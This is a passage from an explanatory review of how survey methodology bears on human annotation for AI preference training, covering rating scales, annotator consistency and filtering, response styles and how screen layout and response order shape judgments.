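Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that AI developers should use what survey researchers have learned, because annotators and survey respondents go through similar steps. Both have to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and match it to one of the available answers. An annotator may be sure that a response is useful apart from one wrong date, but not whether to rate it 3 or 4. The answer options can also change how someone understands the question.

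Unlike survey respondents, who usually answer many different questions about themselves, annotators answer the same few questions about hundreds of items. The diners in Preston and Colman's study were rating their own experience, but an annotator may have to read a long answer on an unfamiliar subject. If that makes annotators less consistent, the gains from extra scale points should level off sooner.

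The argument has some direct support. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They reported more of both when the two questions were on separate screens, as survey research would predict, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better. But many of Eckman and colleagues' other suggestions were still hypotheses at the time.

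Several of these suggestions concern the wording of scales. One is to use language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. Another is to put definitions in the question itself, because survey respondents rarely open links to them. Three questions on the InstructGPT rating screen had such links or pop-ups. A third is to test the wording on a few people first and ask what they took it to mean. If half of them think a 3 means "acceptable" and the other half "has a serious fault", adding more points will not help.

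### Labels and direction

Preston and Colman labelled only the ends of their scales, "very poor" and "very good". Labelling every point shows annotators what a 3 means but can also change which points they choose. In a 2010 online experiment, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert found that people chose the ends of the scale less often when every point had a label. A developer who adds labels partway through a project could therefore see fewer top ratings even if the assistant has not changed.

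Labelling every point is practical on a scale of five or seven points, but nobody could write 101 distinct labels. Labels also don't make the steps equal. The distance from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may differ from the distance from "moderately negative" to "strongly negative".

The direction of a scale can matter because some people take the first answer that seems good enough. In a telephone survey that Yan and Keusch reported in 2015, answers on an 11-point scale shifted towards the end that interviewers read out first. If the same happens on screen, a scale that starts with "excellent" would produce higher ratings than one that starts with "very poor". This matters more when a developer combines datasets or discards every response below a fixed rating than when choosing between two responses rated on the same scale, because both of those ratings should shift. Developers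 can measure the effect by reversing the scale for a random half of the annotators.

### Sliders and buttons

Sliders offer many more points than buttons, but the handle's starting position may influence the answer. A visual analogue scale avoids this by having annotators click on a blank line.

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested all three formats on 100 Amazon reviews. Ten crowd workers used each format to judge how positive or negative each review was. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the reviews rather than from the raters.

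| Format | ICC for one rating | Correlation of average rating with the reviewer's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labelled buttons | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.64 | 0.877 |

Han and colleagues recommend the slider, but on these measures it was no better than seven buttons. Workers did finish fastest with the slider, and a single slider rating matched a detailed ranking of the reviews more closely. That ranking had 27 levels, so seven buttons could not have reproduced it fully. Earlier survey experiments they cite found little difference between the formats in reliability or completion time.

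The task made a much bigger difference than the format. When annotators used the slider to rate replies in a conversation, the correlation between them was only about 0.3. Judging a reply is closer to what annotators do for AI assistants than judging whether a review is positive.

### Continuous scales for generated text

*RankME* (2018), by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, seems to provide stronger support for continuous scales. It uses magnitude estimation, in which annotators compare each item with a reference with a fixed score. If the reference scores 100, a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50. The scale has no upper limit. In RankME, annotators also see the outputs of several systems together and score them relative to one another.

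Three crowd workers judged each of 300 short texts that computer systems had written from structured data. They rated naturalness, overall quality and informativeness, either all in one task or in separate tasks. The table shows the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for each arrangement.

| Format | Naturalness, together / separately | Quality, together / separately | Informativeness, together / separately |
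|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | −0.03 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.11 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.82 |

RankME had the highest agreement on all three qualities when workers rated them separately. For overall quality, however, separating the tasks helped more than changing the scale. Separating them raised agreement on the six-point scale from 0.02 to 0.41, and switching to magnitude estimation added another 0.19. Developers who ask for five attribute scores on one screen might therefore gain more by splitting up the questions than by adding points to the scale.

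The experiment also can't show that a finer scale caused the improvement. Magnitude estimation gave workers a reference text as well as more numbers, and RankME also let them see competing texts. Either could have helped them use the scale in the same way as each other. A six-point scale with the same reference text would have separated these effects.

Later studies reached broadly similar conclusions. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), Santhanam and Shaikh had 40 crowd workers use each of four formats and found continuous scales more consistent than a Likert scale or best-worst ranking. Their continuous formats also used reference values. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested six formats with 360 people who judged text summaries or image colours. They recommend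 ranking several options at once and marking the distances between them, which is similar to RankME.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students rate 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, changing only the range of the scale. The intraclass correlation (ICC) of the twelve-person average, a measure of its reliability, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. Their paper, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, is mainly about AI judges, whose scores can also depend on the scale, as *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found.

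Averaging twelve people hides most of their disagreement. Reversing the formula for adding up questions gives an ICC of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. The dip for the 0–10 scale came almost entirely from the six men, whose agreement fell while the women's stayed the same, so one or two people could have caused it. Students could use fractions on every scale, so they could give a rating of 3.7 even on the 0–5 scale. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many points a scale needs.

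As with sliders, the task mattered more than the range of the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC for a single student works out to about 0.79 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.43 for judging answers to open-ended questions. Each figure is based on only 25 items, but the gap between the tasks is far larger than any difference between the ranges.

### Are the steps between ratings equal?

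Ratings are ordinal data if only their order has meaning, and interval data if equal differences between numbers also mean equal differences in quality. As Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, a researcher could replace the labels 1 to 5 on an ordinal scale with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. But the average ratings would change.

The assumed spacing between scale points can decide which assistant looks better. Suppose assistant A gets five ratings of 2 and five of 5, and assistant B gets six ratings of 3 and four of 4. A has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.4. But perhaps a 2 means that the response contains a serious error and is almost as useless as one rated 1. A developer could then reasonably count each 2 as 1.5, which would lower A's average to 3.25 and put B ahead.

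Regression on ratings makes the same assumption. If one annotator gives a response a 2 and another gives it a 5, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, 3.5, which places the response halfway between a 3 and a 4 in quality. Pairs made from one annotator's ratings avoid this assumption if the loss uses only which response scored higher. Averaging several annotators' ratings before making the pairs reintroduces it, as does using the difference between ratings as a margin.

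Averaging ratings treats them as interval data, meaning that the points on the scale are evenly spaced. Most researchers who average ratings don't defend this assumption. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a review of 38 papers that used Likert scales to judge generated text. In 31 of them, the researchers treated the ratings as interval data, but only one paper justified doing so.

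Average ratings can mislead even when the steps on the scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider annotators who round their impressions up to the next whole number. Suppose every response from one assistant is worth 3.9, while half of another assistant's responses are worth 3.1 and half are worth 4.1. The first assistant gets all 4s and the second gets 4s and 5s, so the second has the higher average rating (4.5 versus 4) even though its responses are worse on average (3.6 versus 3.9). This can only happen when the true averages are less than a point apart, which is common when developers compare two versions of the same assistant.

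They recommend continuous scales, which remove nearly all of the rounding. But a slider doesn't guarantee equal steps, because moving from 20 to 40 may mean more to an annotator than moving from 60 to 80. Syiem and Velloso instead recommend ordinal regression, which estimates the boundaries between ratings from the data, much like the learned boundaries for preference strength. This method is still uncommon. In 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they found 28 predictive models of ordinal data, and only 10 used ordinal regression.

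Researchers can assume equal steps between ratings even when they try not to. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write feedback on research papers, uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on its 1-to-5 human ratings to avoid this assumption. But the test starts by subtracting one rating from another, as Syiem and Velloso point out, so it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

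*RbtAct* also reports the share of ratings that are 4 or higher, which depends only on the order of the points. A developer can calculate the share of ratings at or above each point on the scale. If one assistant's share is at least as high as another's at every point and higher at one or more, its average will be higher whatever numbers the developer assigns to the points, as long as they keep the same order. In the earlier example, B has more ratings of 3 or higher and A has more ratings of 5, so which one has the higher average depends on the numbers assigned.

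## Do the answers reflect stable preferences?

Anyone who averages ratings or fits a model to them assumes that each rating records a view the annotator holds. Agreement between annotators can't confirm this, because several people may agree by using the same shortcut, and one person may answer the same question differently a week later.

### Agreement, stability and validity

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that crowdworkers missed some factual errors in AI responses, and missed more when a response sounded assertive. Annotators who all trust a confident tone will agree with each other, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to reward confidence.

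Test-retest reliability measures how consistently individual annotators judge the same item when they see it again. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same response only 68% of the time overall.

Stable annotators can also disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.37 for overall similarity. Yet individual raters were highly consistent when they saw a pair again much later with the responses in the opposite order. They seem to have had steady but different ideas of what makes two responses similar.

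A reproducible average is also weak evidence of stable individual preferences, because a group's average can stay the same even if many of its members would change their answers. For example, *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its preference data into random halves and got nearly the same overall results from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. That figure measures the stability of the group's preference, not of each person's answers.

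Stable answers can still lack construct validity, which means they may not measure the quality they are supposed to measure, such as correctness. A valid correctness score should fall when someone adds a false claim to a response, and it should not rise when someone rewrites the same claims in a more confident tone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could repeat the same answers every week, but at least one would be measuring a different quality from the one the developer meant.

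### Do people have a preference before someone asks?

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers don't reflect an actual opinion. In interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, he found that their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated over time. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced a weaker match. He concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered more or less at random.

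Researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers people give without having a real opinion. They dispute whether inconsistent answers are non-attitudes, because vague questions can also make people with real opinions look inconsistent, as Christopher Achen argued in 1975. An annotation task can have both problems, since annotators have to answer to get paid, even if they have no opinion, and "Which response is better?" is a vague question.

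Other answers reflect real considerations that people combine into a preference only when asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. One gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer gamble when comparing the two directly, then put a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each separately.

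A price is an amount of money, so naming a price probably draws attention to the $16 prize. Carelessness alone should produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. Ratings and comparisons of AI responses conflict in the same way, although it is less clear how many of these conflicts are random error.

Slovic later described preferences as often "constructed" in this way. Constructed preferences can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. But the model represents that preference the same way whether the other 25% of choices came from weighing other legitimate considerations or from a change in the wording or order on the screen.

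### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to AI models and scored the responses without guidelines on what makes a response good. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, rather than AI responses, from 0 to 100.

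The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. An appendix lists 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The prompts in a pair were similar, but the responses could be completely different, and annotators are supposed to score different responses differently. When the researchers also required identical responses, 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs were excluded, either by this requirement or before it was applied.

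The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
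| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. For example, the researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference behind the scores. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of those cases, not of the whole dataset.

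Some of these cases may not test stability over time. After the first message in a PRISM conversation, people score two responses from the same model side by side, and the two can be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a thank-you message got the same reply about investment tips both times. The two replies seem more likely to have appeared together on one screen than to have matched by coincidence across two conversations. Scoring identical responses 100 and 50 is still odd, but the difference may come from the layout rather than from a change of mind.

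PluriHarms tested whether wording changed people's ratings. The 673 observations came from only seven pairs of prompts. In three of the pairs, the two prompts were meant to be equally harmful, but 16.7% of the ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

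In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but 7.9% of people rated the other one more harmful by more than 15 points. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so people may have seen a real difference between them. There is good evidence that annotators sometimes contradict themselves, but these percentages are rough.

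### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but the paper's detailed results support smaller effects.

The 13.19 points are the difference between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. The average for everyone is about midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points. To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

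Even the 11.3% figure may have little to do with consistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, which a small shift can easily move across the threshold of 50. Keeping a random half of the annotators would probably flip some labels too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The measure of consistency is a bigger problem. Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

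$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for a random set of that annotator's ratings}}$$

Suppose each theme contains both mild and serious requests. An annotator who gives 90 to every request about children and 30 to every request about privacy has zero variance within each theme, and so looks perfectly consistent. Another annotator who gives 20 to the mild requests and 100 to the serious ones in both themes gets a ratio of about 1, the level expected from random grouping, despite having paid more attention to what each prompt asked for.

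Annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings (the correlation was −0.65), possibly because people who treat every prompt on an alarming topic as dangerous would have both low ratios and high ratings. If so, filtering on this ratio would remove people who distinguish between requests on the same topic. Ordinary noise could also explain the correlation. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 50, so if attentive people average 65, random clickers will look permissive.

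Demographic traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't disproportionately exclude a particular group, but it can still remove a point of view. Li and colleagues found that harm ratings themselves varied with education, gender and politics, though these and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested filters for removing spammers on two datasets in which the spammers were already known. The filters ranked annotators by three methods, including agreement with others, and removed the lowest-ranked. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. Beyond that, they increasingly removed honest people who disagreed, and the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. Spammers made up 15% of one dataset and 19% of the other, but most of them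 answered much like everyone else.

The spammers who stood out tended to give fixed answers rather than random ones. Repeating questions would miss an annotator who rates everything 4, because their answers never change. With comparisons, swapping the two responses the second time would at least catch someone who always clicks on the left.

Repeated items are still useful because they don't penalise unusual opinions. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, and a careful annotator and an expert both reflect that split. They will agree on 52% of such pairs, while someone flipping a coin will agree with the expert on 50%. It would take thousands of pairs to tell the careful annotator from the coin-flipper. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead. In their model,

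$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

where η is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully and δ is how often a careful annotator's second answer is effectively a guess.

If an annotator gives the same answer 80% of the time, η × (1 − δ) is 0.6. The annotator may be careful on 60% of pairs and never waver on those, or careful on every pair and change sides on 20% of them. The researchers assume that δ is small, so they treat inconsistency mainly as lack of effort. That assumption is reasonable when one response is clearly better, but less so for close or value-laden comparisons. A developer who pays or dismisses annotators on this basis could penalise careful people for being undecided.

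### When annotators use the scale differently

Annotators with stable preferences can still differ in how they use a rating scale. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. Some people favour the ends of the scale, while cautious ones stay near the middle. Others tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so they may say yes both to "Is this response clear?" and to "Is this response confusing?" Wording half the items in reverse exposes that habit.

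In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) distinguish how people use a rating scale from how well their scores reflect severity. They check whether a person gives higher scores to items that are more likely to be unsafe, and whether those scores separate safe items from unsafe ones. Someone who uses only 0 and 4 may separate safe from unsafe items very well but can't show finer differences in severity.

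Suppose one annotator gives half of all responses a 4 and the rest a 5, while another uses each rating from 1 to 5 equally often. They disagree about two responses.

| | Narrow-range annotator | Full-range annotator | Raw average | Standardised average | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.15 | −0.43 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | −0.15 | 0.43 |

Response 2 has the higher raw average because the full-range annotator's two-point preference outweighs the other's one-point preference. Averaging raw ratings treats each number as meaning the same thing for both annotators. In practice, it gives more influence to people who spread out their ratings.

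Standardising subtracts the annotator's average from each rating and divides the result by the annotator's standard deviation. The narrow-range annotator has an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the step from 4 to 5 becomes 2 standard deviations. The full-range annotator has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the step from 2 to 4 becomes only 1.41 standard deviations, and Response 1 now wins.

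This correction assumes that both annotators saw responses of equal quality and variety. If the narrow-range annotator had been rating a newer, better model, standardising would erase the improvement. It would also erase an annotator's sincere belief that most prompts are harmless. Standardising also fails for someone who gives every response a 5, because their standard deviation is zero.

The last column uses a Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch. The version here gives every annotator personal thresholds. The probability that annotator r gives response i a rating k steps above the lowest one in use is

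$$P(k) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{k} (\theta_i - \tau_{rm})\right)$$

where θ is the response's quality and τ is the level at which the annotator is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring ratings. (For k = 0, the sum is zero.) The example puts the narrow-range annotator's only threshold at 0 and the other's at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

Response 2 comes out ahead again because, in this model, the order always follows the raw totals when the same annotators rate every response. Personal thresholds change the order only when different people rate different responses. If the narrow-range annotator gives one response a 4 and the full-range annotator gives another a 4, the raw ratings tie. The model ranks the full-range annotator's response higher because 4 is the narrow-range annotator's lowest rating. Other ordinal models weigh the ratings differently, so the order can depend on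 the choice of model.

*VetScore* (2026) fitted this kind of model to ratings of how harmful claims in veterinary advice could be. The annotators were about equally strict overall, but their thresholds differed substantially. The basic model in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrects only for strictness, so it would have missed most of these differences.

The threshold model needs many ratings from each person and enough shared items to connect them. It also assumes that everyone is judging the same underlying quality, so if one annotator values detail and another values brevity, it treats their disagreement as random error. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from stable individual tendencies and from particular pairs of annotators who consistently agreed or clashed, and adjusting thresholds would not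 remove disagreement of this kind.

Correcting for differences between groups of annotators carries the same risk. The two companies that supplied labels for *HelpSteer3-Preference* gave preference ratings that clustered at different strengths. Standardising the ratings by company would also remove any part of that gap that came from real differences between the companies' prompts.

### Training people to answer as the model assumes

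Developers can also change how people answer instead of correcting the answers later. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game. People learned how many points each event was worth, then compared short paths taken by a vehicle.

When people choose between two paths through a game, an algorithm could assume that they prefer the path that earns more points, or the one that shows better decisions. These two rules can conflict. Someone who wins the lottery has a good result, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other. The table shows whether people's answers moved closer to the rule, and whether an algorithm using that rule learned the game's rewards better from those answers than from a control group's.

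| Change | Points earned | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each path | Closer; better learning | Closer; better learning |
| Teach people to calculate it | Closer; worse learning | Closer; better learning |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Closer; better learning | No closer; better learning |
| Reword the question | Slightly closer; better learning | No significant change; better learning |

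Rewording the question was the easiest change. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", while one alternative asked about immediate outcomes and the other about decision-making. In a version of the game with random events, neither alternative moved people significantly towards its intended rule, and one moved them towards a different rule. The conditions in the first row had about 40 people each, but all the others had only nine or ten.

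The results don't transfer directly to AI assistants. The researchers say these rules usually make no difference when people judge single responses, but could matter for long conversations or tasks with many steps. For ordinary comparisons, the closest equivalent is to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

One objection is that this adapts people to the model, when the model should be adapted to people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not what they value. They could check this in the game because they had taught every participant the rewards. In real annotation work, nobody knows the annotators' true values, so a developer can't tell whether training annotators has clarified their preferences or replaced them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that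 changing what people believed about a self-driving car's abilities changed which driving they preferred.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that Rasch measurement similarly requires the data to fit the model. But in Rasch measurement, a poor fit is a sign that something is wrong with the questions or the raters. Training annotators until their answers fit could remove that sign without fixing the problem.

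Some guidance is still acceptable despite this objection, because no wording is neutral. "Which do you prefer?" leaves annotators to choose their own criteria, and they may choose different ones each time. Telling them to judge accuracy before style clarifies the question, but telling them to prefer the shorter response dictates the answer and would produce high test-retest reliability even if no one wanted shorter responses. A developer therefore needs a check outside the labels, such as verified facts or which response people actually use. The game had such a check, which showed that the algorithm learned the rewards less well from people who had learned to calculate points, even though they followed the rule closely. The answers alone would have hidden this failure.

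## How does the screen layout change judgments?

Annotators may judge the same two responses differently if the screen presents them differently. According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), annotators using the usual side-by-side screen have to read the conversation and both responses, look for passages that cover the same point, go back and forth between them, and combine all the differences into one choice.

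Side-by-side display works well for short answers. If one response dates an event to 1912 and the other to 1921, an annotator will probably notice. In long responses, the two dates may be several paragraphs apart, and the annotator has to remember one while looking for the other. Side-by-side display is also little help with a mistake that both responses share, because there is no difference to notice.

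### One at a time or side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested both displays on translated news articles. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said whether one of two translations was better or they were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The table shows how much they agreed about which translation was better (Krippendorff's alpha) and how often two translations tied.

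| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Ties, Chinese to English | Ties, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| Mark errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Choose the better one, side by side | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Agreement was barely higher when annotators chose between two translations side by side than when they judged each translation alone. It was much higher only when English-to-German translators saw the two versions together and also marked the errors in them.

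The display had a clearer effect on consistency. When two translations contain the same error, a translator should mark it in both. Translators did so 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German when they saw one translation at a time, and 68% and 79% when they saw the two together. This probably explains the extra ties, since marking a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference between them.

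However, consistency also rose for pairs of translations that had never been on screen together, to 47% and 64%, about half of the full gain. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general. Alternatively, the translators may have become more experienced or more familiar with the texts, because they did the single-translation task in 2023 and the other two in 2024. The other half of the gain is better evidence that the layout itself improved consistency.

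Seeing an alternative also seems to help people find errors. The researchers reviewed 50 passages from one Chinese-to-English system and found many accuracy errors that translators had marked in the side-by-side display but missed in the single display. If two translations of a sentence disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so translators have a reason to check. The opposite can happen with AI judges. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), they found a smaller share of the errors when they saw translations side by side, although they ranked the translations better.

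A neighbouring response could also distort a judgment by making an average response look good or bad. One system in the German experiment had nearly the same error score beside two different partners (−0.29 and −0.31). But both partners were about as good as the system itself, so this is only weak evidence against such an effect. In Bansal and colleagues' ratings of responses shown together and singly, the effect could not be clearly distinguished from ordinary noise.

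Neither experiment tested InstructGPT's arrangement, in which annotators rate each response individually and then rank the responses. In principle, this combines a careful reading of each response with a direct comparison. A useful experiment would compare it with an ordinary side-by-side screen, using the same annotators for both.

### Does it matter which response comes first?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. With thousands of pairs, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour whichever response they read last.

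Annotators also rated the second response as more helpful more often than the first (39.3% of pairs versus 33.9%). This doesn't establish whether the second responses were better or their position influenced the ratings, because annotators could see both responses while rating them.

The strength of the preferences is a better clue to why the second response won more often. Raters slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of all pairs and the first in 14.8%. For stronger preferences, the figures work out to 23.1% and 21.7%, which is much closer to even. If better models had written the second responses, the gap should be at least as large among the stronger preferences. A habit of favouring the last response would matter most when the two are close in quality, which fits the larger gap among slight preferences. Position is therefore the more likely cause, though both may contribute.

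A developer can separate the effect of position from the preference for a model by showing the responses in random order. Suppose annotators choose model X over model Y 70% of the time when X is second and 60% of the time when X is first. If X is always second, the developer sees only the 70% and can't tell how much of it comes from position. With random order, X wins 65% of the time overall and the second response wins 55% of the time, so the developer can measure both effects.

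Showing responses in random order stops position from favouring one model over another, but some annotators will still choose a response because of where it is on the screen, and those labels add noise to the training data.

Position bias can also vary between annotators. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes how to estimate it for each person from randomly ordered comparisons. Written in the form of the Bradley-Terry model, the idea is

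$$P(\text{left preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{left}) - r(\text{right}) + \gamma)}}$$

where γ is the annotator's bias towards the left. If γ is 0.2, the annotator picks the left response 55% of the time when the two are equally good. The method assumes that γ is zero for most people. A very large value identifies someone who always clicks on the same side, and a moderate one may belong to someone who does so only when tired or confused.

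Another approach is to show the same pair twice with the positions swapped. Anyone who picks the left response both times has changed their mind about which response is better. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this test on AI judges and crowd workers. The workers chose the same position both times in 20% of cases, compared with about 25% for someone choosing at random.

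A perfectly consistent annotator would score 0% on this measure. The 20% is the higher of two figures, one for choosing the first position twice and one for choosing the second position twice. It does not show position bias on its own, because the bias is the difference between the two figures. If the other figure was also close to 20%, the workers were inconsistent but did not favour a position, whereas if it was close to zero, they favoured one strongly.

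Other evidence suggests that position matters more in long lists. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it switched to random order. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. The effect may be smaller in paid work, because annotators are supposed to read everything, while website visitors can stop when they find a good answer. It is still a reason to shuffle the responses when annotators rank nine at a time.

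In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students compared projects they had already given the same grade and showed no significant tendency to prefer the ones they had seen later. Order bias in human comparisons therefore seems to be small or absent in some settings, and it is often much larger in AI judges.

### The order of questions and items

A screen may show several questions about one response together or one at a time. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested five versions of a screen for labelling tweets as offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. They randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to the versions and had three people label each of 3,000 tweets in every version. They trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each version and tested each copy on new tweets with labels from all five.

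The table shows the models' balanced accuracy and how many tweets got each label. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Offensive | Hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
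| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The researchers suggest two explanations for the low figures for the shared screen: some workers may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made people focus on the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

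The models trained on single-screen labels were the worst at detecting offensive language, whichever version's labels the researchers used for testing. The results for hate speech showed no such pattern, and one of the two-screen versions produced the least accurate model. The researchers do not consider any version clearly the best. They suggest using several in one project, so that the data don't all carry the effects of a single layout.

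Workers also gave each label less often when its question came in their second pass through the tweets. They labeled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second. For the hateful label, the shares were 33.5% and 31.8%. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it.

The direction of such effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, workers called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen. With two screens, the figure fell to 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order of the questions. In the later study, using two screens raised it. But in both studies, workers found more hate speech when that question came first (46.6% against 39.3% in the earlier one).

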